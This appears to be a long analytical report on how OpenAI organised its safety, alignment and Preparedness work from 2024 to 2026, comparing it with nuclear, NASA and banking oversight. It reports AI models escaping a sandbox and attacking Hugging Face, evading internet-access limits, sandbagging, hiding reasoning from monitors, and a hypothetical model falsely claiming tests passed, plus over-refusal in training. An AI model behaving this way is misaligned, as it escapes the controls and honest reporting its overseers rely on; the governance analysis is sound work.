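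*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), by Mu, Helyar, Heidecke and colleagues including Vallone, Schulman, Achiam and Weng, used a more careful version of this sum. The researchers broke the rules into small yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contains an apology or sounds judgemental, and had a language model answer them. Instead of picking the weights by hand, they calculated them from example answers they had ranked from best to worst, so their choices still affected the weights through the ranking.

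The method scored 97.1 out of 100 on a safety measure that credits a model both for avoiding unsafe answers and for not refusing harmless requests. Ordinary human feedback scored 91.7, largely because the model trained on it refused too much. Better technique can therefore make a model safer without making it much less useful, which is a good reason to have safety researchers close to training. Past some point, though, more safety still means less usefulness, and a company in a hurry may not take the time to find the better technique.

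OpenAI got this balance wrong in April 2025, when an update unintentionally made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

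The manager who matters most for such choices is the lowest one in charge of both sides, who can settle a disagreement without asking anyone higher up. If model policy was in Safety Systems, the lowest manager it shared with post-training was Altman until March 2026 and Chen after that. Chen was probably already the lowest shared manager for alignment research and post-training. For the Model Behavior staff, it has been the post-training lead since September 2025. If an engineer there thinks ChatGPT has become too eager to please, and a colleague likes what the change has done for its ratings, they now take their disagreement to the post-training lead, whose first job is to make the model better.

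## What happened to the Preparedness team

Alignment research and model policy changed managers between 2024 and 2026. The Preparedness team repeatedly lost its leader, and OpenAI and the Financial Times have disagreed since August 2026 about whether the team still exists.

The Preparedness team started with unusually specific duties. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the company's rules on catastrophic risk, required the team to test models, keep a scorecard of how dangerous they were in each area, forecast when risks would rise, and look for kinds of risk not yet listed. The team was to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask the advisory group for an urgent review. One team was therefore supposed to know about all of these risks, and executives and board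 members knew whom to ask about them.

| Period | Head of Preparedness |
|---|---|
| Until July 2024 | Aleksander Madry |
| July to November 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng |
| November 2024 to about late March 2025 | Candela, apparently alone |
| About late March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody, as far as is known |
| February to about the end of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro |
| Since about the end of July 2026 | Nobody, as far as is known |

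### Candela's exit

Candela announced on LinkedIn in mid-April 2025 that he had left the job. OpenAI made no announcement of its own. He wrote that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to build things again. His profile now listed him as "Former Head of Preparedness".

Obsolete asked who was now responsible. The spokesperson who described Agarwal's role in governance also said that several teams shared the preparedness work itself, each focused on an area such as capabilities, evaluations or safeguards. The spokesperson said that Candela had helped prepare the new version of the framework and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity", but does not seem to have named a successor.

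OpenAI published that new version the same day, shortly after Obsolete got in touch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer mentions a Preparedness team. It usually describes the tasks that the 2023 version assigned to the team, but without specifying who does them. For example, test results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI does not specify who writes it. OpenAI also dropped the monthly report to the board and the team's standing duty to look for unlisted risks, although it kept a broader process for deciding which risks to track. The company can hardly have rewritten the document in the hours after a journalist's question, so it had probably decided earlier to stop assigning the work to a named team.

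A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" even for people inside the company, and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. This is one person's account, but outsiders had the same difficulty. Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* reports that Candela announced in July 2025 that he was leaving Preparedness to lead recruiting. The LinkedIn post shows that he had stepped down as head by April, so recruiting was probably his second move. The position of head then stayed vacant for about ten months.

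### The search for a successor

Altman advertised the job on X on 27 December 2025. He warned that it would be stressful and wrote that OpenAI's models were "starting to present some real challenges" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). He wanted someone to help work out how defenders could use a model's hacking skills without attackers doing the same, how to release biological capabilities, and how to run systems that can improve themselves. Rogelberg's article names Madry as the previous head and omits Candela, who had held the job for about eight months.

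OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing put the job in Safety Systems, on a "small, high-impact team". The salary was $555,000 plus equity, more than the top of the range OpenAI offers its alignment researchers. The new head would be the "directly responsible leader" for the tests of what a model can do, the threat models (detailed accounts of how someone could use those abilities to cause a disaster) and the safeguards, which OpenAI had spread across several teams in April. OpenAI wanted all three to fit together across hacking, biology and other risks.

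This is fairly good evidence that the company was dissatisfied with the arrangement it had described to Obsolete. It had divided up the work for most of a year and was now offering a large salary to someone who would bring it together.

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that AI could bring great benefits but also "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and that there was little time to prepare.

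OpenAI does not seem to have said who Scandinaro reported to. His post was in Safety Systems, so his manager was most likely Heidecke. If so, Scandinaro went from two steps below Altman to three after the March memo, then to four when Jain, who reported to Glaese, replaced Heidecke, all within about five months.

He has since stepped down as head but stayed at OpenAI. The Next Web reported in August that he now works on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which in turn helps build one that is better still. He may lead OpenAI's work on self-improvement risk, but the company did not name the person who does. There seems to be no later report on his role.

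### The dispute of August 2026

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Nobody seemed to have lost a job, according to The Next Web's summary. The report quoted Brockman as saying that the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not paying enough attention.

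An OpenAI spokesperson replied on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and pointed to the three research leaders under Jain for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrects an earlier version based on the Financial Times report. Engadget apologises for the inaccurate information and says it understands that the only change to the team is that Scandinaro no longer heads it. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to the top of its original article, admitted that it should have asked for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

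In both accounts, OpenAI still does the work, and different senior people are responsible for different subjects. The Financial Times described these leaders as belonging to existing teams, while OpenAI said they reported to Jain. These descriptions could both be true if those teams are part of Safety Systems.

Accounts differ on whether the people doing this work are still a team, partly, perhaps, because they use the word differently. Suppose a dozen people reported to Scandinaro in June and to three separate leaders in August, with the same tasks. OpenAI could truthfully say that the team still existed, and an employee could truthfully tell a journalist that it did not, because nobody below Jain was in charge of it. It would help to know whether the three leaders share staff and a budget, and whether they write one assessment of each model or three, but OpenAI does not seem to have said.

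The denial deserves considerable weight, since it was on the record and OpenAI knows how its own staff are organised. But a list of three leaders is weak evidence that a single team exists. Brockman's reference to a restructuring also fits badly with the claim that only one person's job changed, though he may well have meant the wider July reorganisation. The most likely explanation is that most of the staff carried on with the same work in Safety Systems, and that OpenAI abolished or left empty the one job whose holder had to combine their results.

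The Next Web's original article went further, saying that senior people "inside the teams shipping the product" made the decisions. OpenAI's reply makes this doubtful, because the leaders report to the head of safety. The leaders are closer than Candela was to the people who build models, but only because all of Safety Systems is closer.

In April 2025 the spokesperson described a division by type of work, such as evaluations or safeguards. By August 2026 OpenAI had divided the work by subject, and the three subjects match the three categories of dangerous capability that the 2025 framework tracks. The advantage is that one person is responsible for each category. It is less clear who is responsible for dangers that affect all three, such as a model that deliberately does badly in safety tests, which OpenAI calls sandbagging.

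### How one model would fare

Dividing the work by subject makes the most difference when a model shows moderate signs of two risks at once. The numbers in this example are invented, but the thresholds come from the 2025 framework.

OpenAI tests a new model's hacking ability and finds that it breaks out of a sandbox in 1 out of 200 attempts. In separate tests, the model runs machine-learning experiments for hours without help. When a missing permission or other obstacle blocks an experiment, the model tries to get around it 1 time in 10.

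Both results would probably fall short of "High", the level at which a category's extra safeguards become compulsory. For hacking, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit valuable security flaws. For self-improvement, it has to help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024.

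OpenAI then puts the model to work on its own research, where it runs into a block 400 times a week. If each attempt to get round a block is about as likely to succeed as an attempt in the hacking tests, the expected number of escapes is

400 × 1/10 × 1/200 = 0.2 a week,

or about one every five weeks.

With a separate leader for each of the three risk areas, the cyber leader knows that 1 attempt in 200 succeeds, which looks reassuring. The self-improvement leader knows how often the model meets a block and how often it tries to get round one, which may look like simple persistence. The leader for biological and chemical risks has nothing to report. Each can correctly conclude that the model is below High, but none of them has to multiply these rates together.

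With a single team, the head reads both sets of results and is more likely to see the connection. The head can also order a combined test, in which the testers give the model a research task in a deliberately weak sandbox, block the permitted route, and watch what it does.

OpenAI was aware of this kind of problem. In 2023 it wrote that its risk categories were "likely to interact with each other". In 2025 it warned that a model that could both get past sandboxes or monitoring and act alone for long periods might compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. The 2025 framework therefore requires a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, but only once the model has reached High in at least one category. The requirement does not apply to the model in the example, which has not reached High in any category.

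The 2023 version had a "medium" level, which this model would probably have received twice on the same scorecard. A medium rating did not stop a launch, but a board member reading the monthly report would at least have seen the two ratings side by side. OpenAI removed the low and medium levels in 2025, saying they played no practical part in the work.

A single team, however, may get the numbers wrong. A few generalists who cover every subject might test the model's hacking with poor tools and find that only 1 attempt in 2,000 succeeds. They would multiply correctly and expect about one escape a year, but a specialist with better tools would find that the true figure is 1 in 200. A single head who thinks self-improvement is far-fetched can also neglect it for the whole company, whereas a leader responsible only for self-improvement has good reason to keep raising it.

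The three leaders' results all go to Jain and to the Safety Advisory Group, but Jain also has the rest of Safety Systems to run. The group reviews all the categories before a launch and can ask for deeper tests. It works mainly from reports, though, so one of its members would have to notice the connection between two results that each look harmless.

OpenAI partly filled this gap in its written policy in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a category called loss of control, which covers self-improvement, deception and unauthorised action. One example in the category's middle tier is a model that can find and exploit gaps in the systems that monitor it. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. The spokesperson's list in August did not include a leader for loss of control as a whole, although the self-improvement leader may cover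 it.

Having one team doesn't guarantee safety either. Scandinaro was apparently still head of Preparedness in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, although his team may not have been responsible for containing models during tests.

### Evidence since August

OpenAI was still carrying out serious assessments a month after the team was reportedly disbanded. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

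The rating shows that the staff who test models for hacking ability could still reach a conclusion inconvenient for the company. It does little to settle the dispute, because the Financial Times had also reported that the work continued. It also concerns a single subject, where a specialist leader should do best. A model with middling results in two areas would be a better test, but OpenAI has less reason to publish a long account of such a model.

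In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards by the stage a model has reached: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse after release. Dividing responsibility by stage could catch the problem in the example, because whoever runs the sandboxes has to consider both a model's hacking and its persistence. But the company could still divide its staff by subject.

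As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have named a new head of Preparedness or the three research leaders. It waited about nine months after Candela left to advertise his job, so four months without a successor to Scandinaro is only weak evidence that it has abolished the post.

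## The argument for putting safety inside research

OpenAI's leaders say that the moves of 2026 give safety work more influence. In his July memo, quoted by Zeff, Chen explained the moves by saying that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", the gaps between releases had shrunk, and the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen added in a statement to Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions."

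Faster releases leave less time for safety review. Suppose, for illustration, that the final safety review of a model takes three weeks. That is about 12% of the cycle if the company releases a model every six months, but half if it releases one every six weeks. The company could then cut the review short, release models less often, or do most of the checking while the model is still in training. Checking during training only works if the testers know what the trainers plan to do next week. Chen seems to have taken the pace as given, although he is one of the people who set it.

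### The defence of 2024

OpenAI had made much the same case when it dissolved Superalignment. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said the move into the research teams had begun "weeks ago", so it may have planned the change before Sutskever and Leike resigned. Four days later, OpenAI (2024) wrote in a statement on its safety practices that it favoured an approach in which "safety measures are integrated into the development process from the outset." Quartz reported that Altman and Brockman, replying to Leike, called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

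Several AI safety experts outside the company agreed, telling The Information that separating Superalignment from the other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, later said that other teams were doing some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. He estimated that about 200 people were working on safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. His account suggests that the work didn't simply stop, but "some" could mean a little or nearly all of it. Kokotajlo also estimated to Fortune (2024) that almost half of the AGI safety staff had left by that August.

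The two defences are a little hard to reconcile. If OpenAI had built safety into development from the outset in 2024, it is unclear why safety needed an earlier role in 2026. Perhaps the first claim was overstated, or the faster pace had undone an arrangement that once worked well.

Executives have made almost all of the public case for putting safety inside research. Glaese and Jain, who now run the merged teams, do not seem to have commented publicly on the merger, and neither does Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI. Pachocki, the chief scientist, has published the best technical material for the argument, though he was writing about alignment, not about who should manage whom.

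### The premises

OpenAI has not set out the argument step by step, but it seems to go like this:

1. Training determines many of the properties that make a model safe or dangerous.
2. People who review a finished model find its problems when they are expensive to fix.
3. A separate safety team lacks the access, compute and standing to change how researchers train a model.
4. So a company will build safer models if its safety staff belong to the research organisation.

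### How much training decides

The first premise is mostly true. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes two main ways of aligning a model, both kinds of training. In one, an automated judge scores the model's actions against written principles. In the other, developers choose training text that encourages good behaviour. Other parts of the training can make either one fail. For instance, a model that starts with good habits may learn to distort its reasoning if developers then train it hard enough on very difficult goals.

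He also writes that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress." One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Monitoring works best if the model has not been trained to make that reasoning look good, because a model penalized for bad thoughts may learn to hide them. OpenAI therefore tries not to score the reasoning in training. It also hid the reasoning from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look better. If training had already made the reasoning unreliable for monitoring, a safety reviewer who arrived a week before the launch could not have fixed it.

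But developers also add some important safeguards outside the model, such as filters and sandboxes. The attack on Hugging Face involved failures in both the agents' behaviour and the sandbox. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to a limit they had learned by not trying to manipulate people, but went well beyond their task in other ways. Better training might have prevented that. The sandbox's failure to contain them was a computer security problem, and OpenAI had put its security team under Brockman in March, in a different organisation from research.

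### The same flaw, found early and late

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a good, if silly, example of the consequences of discovering a problem late. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them. OpenAI looked into the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%.

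Nobody found the mentions of goblins very alarming until they became more frequent in GPT-5.4. Researchers then traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The automated score used in training to reward a nerdy style also favoured answers that mentioned creatures. The habit had spread to answers where nobody had asked for that style.

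OpenAI removed the score and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. When employees tested that model in Codex and saw more goblins in its output, the company could only add a written instruction to suppress them. It also published a command that lets users delete the instruction.

A more dangerous habit would leave the company with similar choices. Suppose a coding model learns to report that its tests have passed when it never ran them. If a safety researcher notices in the second week of training, the engineers can correct the score, return to a version of the model saved before the habit appeared, and lose perhaps four days. If the researcher notices four days before launch, the company can retrain the model and launch weeks late, add an instruction that works most of the time, or release the model as it is.

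A researcher who finds a problem during training needs an engineer to agree to use some chips for four days, but with the same evidence just before launch, the researcher needs an executive to postpone a product. Safety staff who find problems early therefore need much less power to get them fixed. This is probably the best argument for integration, and people who worry only about who can veto a launch tend to miss it.

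So the second premise is sound, but early discovery does not seem to require a shared manager. The safety researcher got goblins added to the check in November 2025, when Heidecke still reported to Altman. OpenAI was already testing unfinished models in 2024. It wrote that it had used weaknesses in earlier versions of GPT-4o to build tests for later ones, with help from more than 70 outside experts. Users complained about the goblins in November and OpenAI did not retire the personality until March, but that delay came mostly from a reasonable judgement that the goblins were harmless.

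### Access, compute and standing

Superalignment is the usual example of a separate safety team that could not get the resources it needed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites people familiar with the team's work who said it never received the compute it was promised.

Supporters of integration can argue that Superalignment was short of resources because it was outside the main research effort. But Leike attributed the shortage to the company's other priorities, which a merger does not change. The team lacked resources even with the chief scientist as one of its heads, and so did Tworek's work inside research.

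The evidence on access is better. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* warns that lessons from earlier models or other training methods may not hold for future ones. If so, safety staff need to study the newest model and know how the researchers trained it. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. That work probably required detailed knowledge of the training.

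A safety team's standing is harder to measure. The Next Web observes that a central risk team can become the place where a company files warnings and then ignores them. A leader who controls the builders can act faster. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems, which no safety team could have ordered. But the interviewer asked why OpenAI had not tested its sandbox properly before the attack on Hugging Face.

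### Working with researchers or for them

The first three premises make a good case that safety staff should work with researchers from the beginning, but they do not show that the head of research should decide the safety staff's pay and priorities. A tester could sit with the training team and see its data while reporting to a separate head of safety.

OpenAI once treated cooperation and independence as separate needs. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that OpenAI had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to ensure "tighter connections across the company". It also announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with the authority to delay a release.

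The history of the 2026 changes also weakens the argument that research leaders should manage safety because the two groups need to cooperate. Altman gave up direct oversight of safety in March to free time for other work, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*. Chen made his argument about coordination four months later. He may well believe it, and it may be right, but it does not seem to have been the original reason for moving safety into research.

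Supporters would answer that a training team sees a tester with a different boss as an outsider, and that people listen to colleagues who share their goals and resources. Brockman said that OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability "all as requirements", and that the first three are "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". On this view, a head of research who must meet all four has a reason to find chips for a safety problem, because OpenAI can't release the model until someone solves it. Glaese may have another kind of influence, because the people training a model can't easily ignore a colleague whose teams supply their data and, if Antoine Buteau's profile is right, measure their results.

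Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, similarly argues that carrying out safety work within a company's competing constraints is harder than deciding what the work should be, according to Wiblin's summary of their interview. He wants more practical research that companies will use. People who hold this view have good reason to want safety researchers close to the people building the models, though Shah was not defending OpenAI's organisational structure.

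This answer is convincing for ordinary work, where a better score or a cleaner dataset helps everyone. It is weaker when a fix would make the company miss its launch date and Chen has to weigh two of his own goals. Supporters can reply that he would weigh them responsibly, and perhaps he would, but the next chief research officer might not.

Pachocki does not think good intentions inside a company are enough. He wants widely mandated safety standards for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Wanting a strong outside check is consistent with wanting safety staff inside research, but the outside check would then have to do much of what an independent safety department is meant to do.

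### What should happen if the argument is right

If integration works as its supporters expect, the results should begin to show in the models OpenAI trained after March 2026:

- OpenAI should correct more flaws during training and patch fewer of them at launch with instructions or filters.
- Its models should become better aligned at least as fast as they become more capable.
- Safety staff should get more chips and people, and should get them sooner. Brockman says that much of Astra's compute went to safety and alignment, but he gave no figure.
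- Coordination should become easier, so that safety checks keep up with the shorter release cycles.
- Research leaders should hold back their own models when the evidence calls for it, without anyone having to force them.

The first models released after the merger provide little evidence of whether it improved safety. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the week of Chen's memo and acknowledged that it showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Safety had been part of research for more than three months by then, but the company may have fixed most of the training plan before the merger. Pachocki wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. He credited advances that OpenAI had been working on "for a long time", so much of that work probably predates the merger. He also reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading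 its models' reasoning.

Launch delays are especially hard to interpret. OpenAI should rarely need to postpone a launch if safety staff catch problems early, but delays should also be rare if research managers talk safety staff out of their objections. Problems that emerge after release, and whether someone inside had warned about them, are more useful evidence than a low number of delays. A delay that research leaders chose themselves would count for more. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the pace of the company's work to new safeguards. By then, however, OpenAI's models had already attacked another company, so its leaders had strong reasons to slow down regardless of who managed the safety staff.

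## The argument for a separate reporting line

Critics of the merger can accept that testers should work closely with the training teams, but they object to the two groups sharing managers. They argue that managers responsible for both building and judging a model have a reason to discount warnings and several quiet ways to do so, even if they are honest and careful.

### How the conflict of interest works

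Chen's main duty is to get better models built, and OpenAI presumably judges him largely on whether he does. A delay hurts him at once because everyone can see that a launch date has slipped. The benefit is usually that an accident doesn't happen, and it is hard to give anyone credit for that.

Suppose a tester asks for ten two-week delays, each to fix a flaw, and two of the flaws would have hurt people. Her manager agrees every time. He sees twenty lost weeks and no accidents, and because the company fixed all ten flaws, he can't tell which two were serious. If his job is to deliver models, he may sincerely decide that she worries too much, and promote a colleague who asked for three delays. Other testers will notice. Even though nobody ever overruled the testers, after a few years the team will have fewer people who would have caught the two serious flaws.

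A separate head of safety would see the same twenty weeks but would not have promised anyone a model. That person would have the opposite bias, because people blame a head of safety more for accidents than for slowness. They might well insist on delays that do no good. The idea is that two managers with opposite biases should argue in front of someone who has to care about both safety and speed.

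Control of the budget is less visible. A research chief who doubts that a test is worth running can leave it in the queue for chips until the model has launched, without ever forbidding it. Leike's complaint, quoted by Lawfare, that his team was "struggling for compute" was about this kind of control.

The managers between a tester and Altman also decide which disagreements he hears about. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each manager passes on half of the doubtful objections and settles the rest. While Heidecke reported to Altman, half would have reached Altman. From March they also had to get past Chen, which would leave a quarter, and if Glaese reports to Chen, only an eighth would have reached Altman since July. Managers should settle most disagreements themselves, and a determined tester can write to Altman directly. But when one executive is in charge of both sides, a dispute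 can end in a conversation that leaves no record, and the board may not know to ask about it.

This argument is based entirely on incentives, which some people resist. It is also hard to test, because there is no record of the objections that testers decide not to raise.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

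He mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error". But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

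Robinson's examples included the attack on Hugging Face and a later failure, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. In the later case, a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as its designers had intended it to. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 gives this account in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

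Robinson also cited Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, companies can't count on learning from their mistakes, because they may not get another attempt.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, whose operators expect mistakes and plan so that no single one can cause a disaster. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026, Engadget) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning." In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with experience of safety in aviation, nuclear power or the financial system. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do,"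 he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This claim has some support. Constantin notes that OpenAI shelved an Astra launch that same week, six months after safety became part of research, because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

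Robinson was writing about culture and speed, and he does not seem to have blamed the reporting lines. He had worked at OpenAI under several arrangements since about the spring of 2023. Lawfare also quoted a similar complaint that Leike made about "shiny products" in 2024, so the pressure to launch predates the 2026 merger. 爱范儿 reports that some readers online focused on Robinson's finances and thought that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they have sold. Stock sales might help explain when someone resigns, but they have no bearing on whether nuclear power stations are a good model for AI companies.

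The nuclear comparison supports a separate reporting line better than the essay does. American nuclear regulations (Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal rules) require the staff who check the quality of a plant's construction and operation to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

Aviation gives weaker support. American airlines must separate the people who inspect critical repairs from the mechanics who make them, but both groups can answer to the same manager higher up. By that standard, Jain's testers and the post-training team could both report up to Chen. Under the nuclear rule they probably could not, because Chen is responsible for the schedule.

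### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked three times for photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers never obtained any.

In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the foam for the physical damage, and NASA's organisation and culture for much of what else went wrong. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for its schedule and budget, and could also waive its technical requirements. Safety staff depended on the same programme for much of their funding. The official who chaired the team managing the flight was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA would have had to postpone if the foam had turned out to be a serious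 danger.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set the technical standards, and nobody else could waive them. It would also verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

They also wanted the authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. Foam had come off the tank on many earlier flights, and because those shuttles had returned safely, managers had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. An AI company could get used to small sandbox escapes in the same way.

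The investigators wanted to move technical decisions out of the shuttle programme to a new authority that would still be part of NASA. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI would be a head of safety who reports to Altman or the board and who alone can approve exceptions to the safety rules.

NASA strengthened its engineering and safety offices after the accident, and a dispute in June 2006 gives some idea of the effect. The chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA redesigned part of the tank's foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely in July. They could not stop the launch, but Griffin knew they opposed it, had to explain his decision, and would have had to answer for it if the shuttle had been lost.

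### Chief risk officers in banks

Banks have a similar problem, because traders and lenders earn money now from risks that may not cause losses for years. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international standards, addressed it in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). The Committee wants large banks to have a chief risk officer, the job that some commentators mistakenly gave Chen in March, and it sets several conditions:

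- The chief risk officer should have no management or financial responsibility for the businesses that earn the bank's revenue.
- The officer should have direct access to the board or its risk committee, and be able to meet them without executive directors in the room.
- The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. If the officer loses the job, the bank should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

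The Committee accepts that the rest of the reporting line will vary between banks. It also accepts that risk managers often work closely with the businesses they check, as long as the risk function remains sufficiently independent of those businesses. This answers much of OpenAI's case for integration, because banks are supposed to combine close cooperation with separate management.

Paul Moore's experience at HBOS, a British bank, shows why regulators wanted the condition about dismissal. Moore was head of regulatory risk until the bank dismissed him in the mid-2000s. In 2009 he told a parliamentary committee that he had warned that HBOS was growing too fast, and that his replacement came from sales and had never worked in risk management. HBOS denied dismissing him for his warnings, and an accounting firm it hired found no substance in his claims. The bank nearly collapsed in 2008. Even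 if HBOS was right about Moore, its chief executive could remove the person whose job was to check the business, and nobody outside the bank could easily find out why.

### Internal audit

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published a more general scheme, the *Three Lines Model*, in 2020. It divides responsibility for risk among three groups. The managers who provide a product are responsible for its risks. Specialists advise those managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and answer to the board.

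Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied an earlier version of the scheme to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks they create, risk and compliance staff would monitor those teams, and auditors would report to the board on both groups. He argued this could expose gaps where each team assumes another is dealing with a risk. OpenAI could have such a gap between its leaders for cyber risk and AI self-improvement.

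In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that internal auditors could also give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and offer employees somewhere to take complaints. He acknowledged that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can win them over, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practice.

Schuett's papers support a separate reporting line less directly than critics of OpenAI might expect. The Institute requires internal auditors to be independent of management, but lets companies combine the work of managers and specialists. Safety Systems already combines them, because its staff both build safeguards and test whether they work. If a filter misses dangerous requests, the head of Safety Systems has to report a failure by her own department. Moving the whole department from Glaese back to Altman would not remove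 that conflict of interest.

### OpenAI's head of safety by banking standards

The table applies the Basel Committee's conditions to the head of Safety Systems, treating OpenAI's research division as the equivalent of a bank's revenue-earning businesses. The comparison is slightly unfair because the division does more than make products, but it does build the models that Safety Systems has to judge.

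| Condition | Until 24 March 2026: Heidecke, under Altman | March to July 2026: Heidecke, under Chen | Since July 2026: Jain, under Glaese |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety organisation is independent of the business it checks | Mostly met: it was outside research | Not met | Not met |
| The head has no duties in that business | Probably met | Probably met, though his superior's main duty was building models | Probably met by Jain; not met by Glaese |
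| The head has direct access to the board | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The board must approve the head's dismissal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

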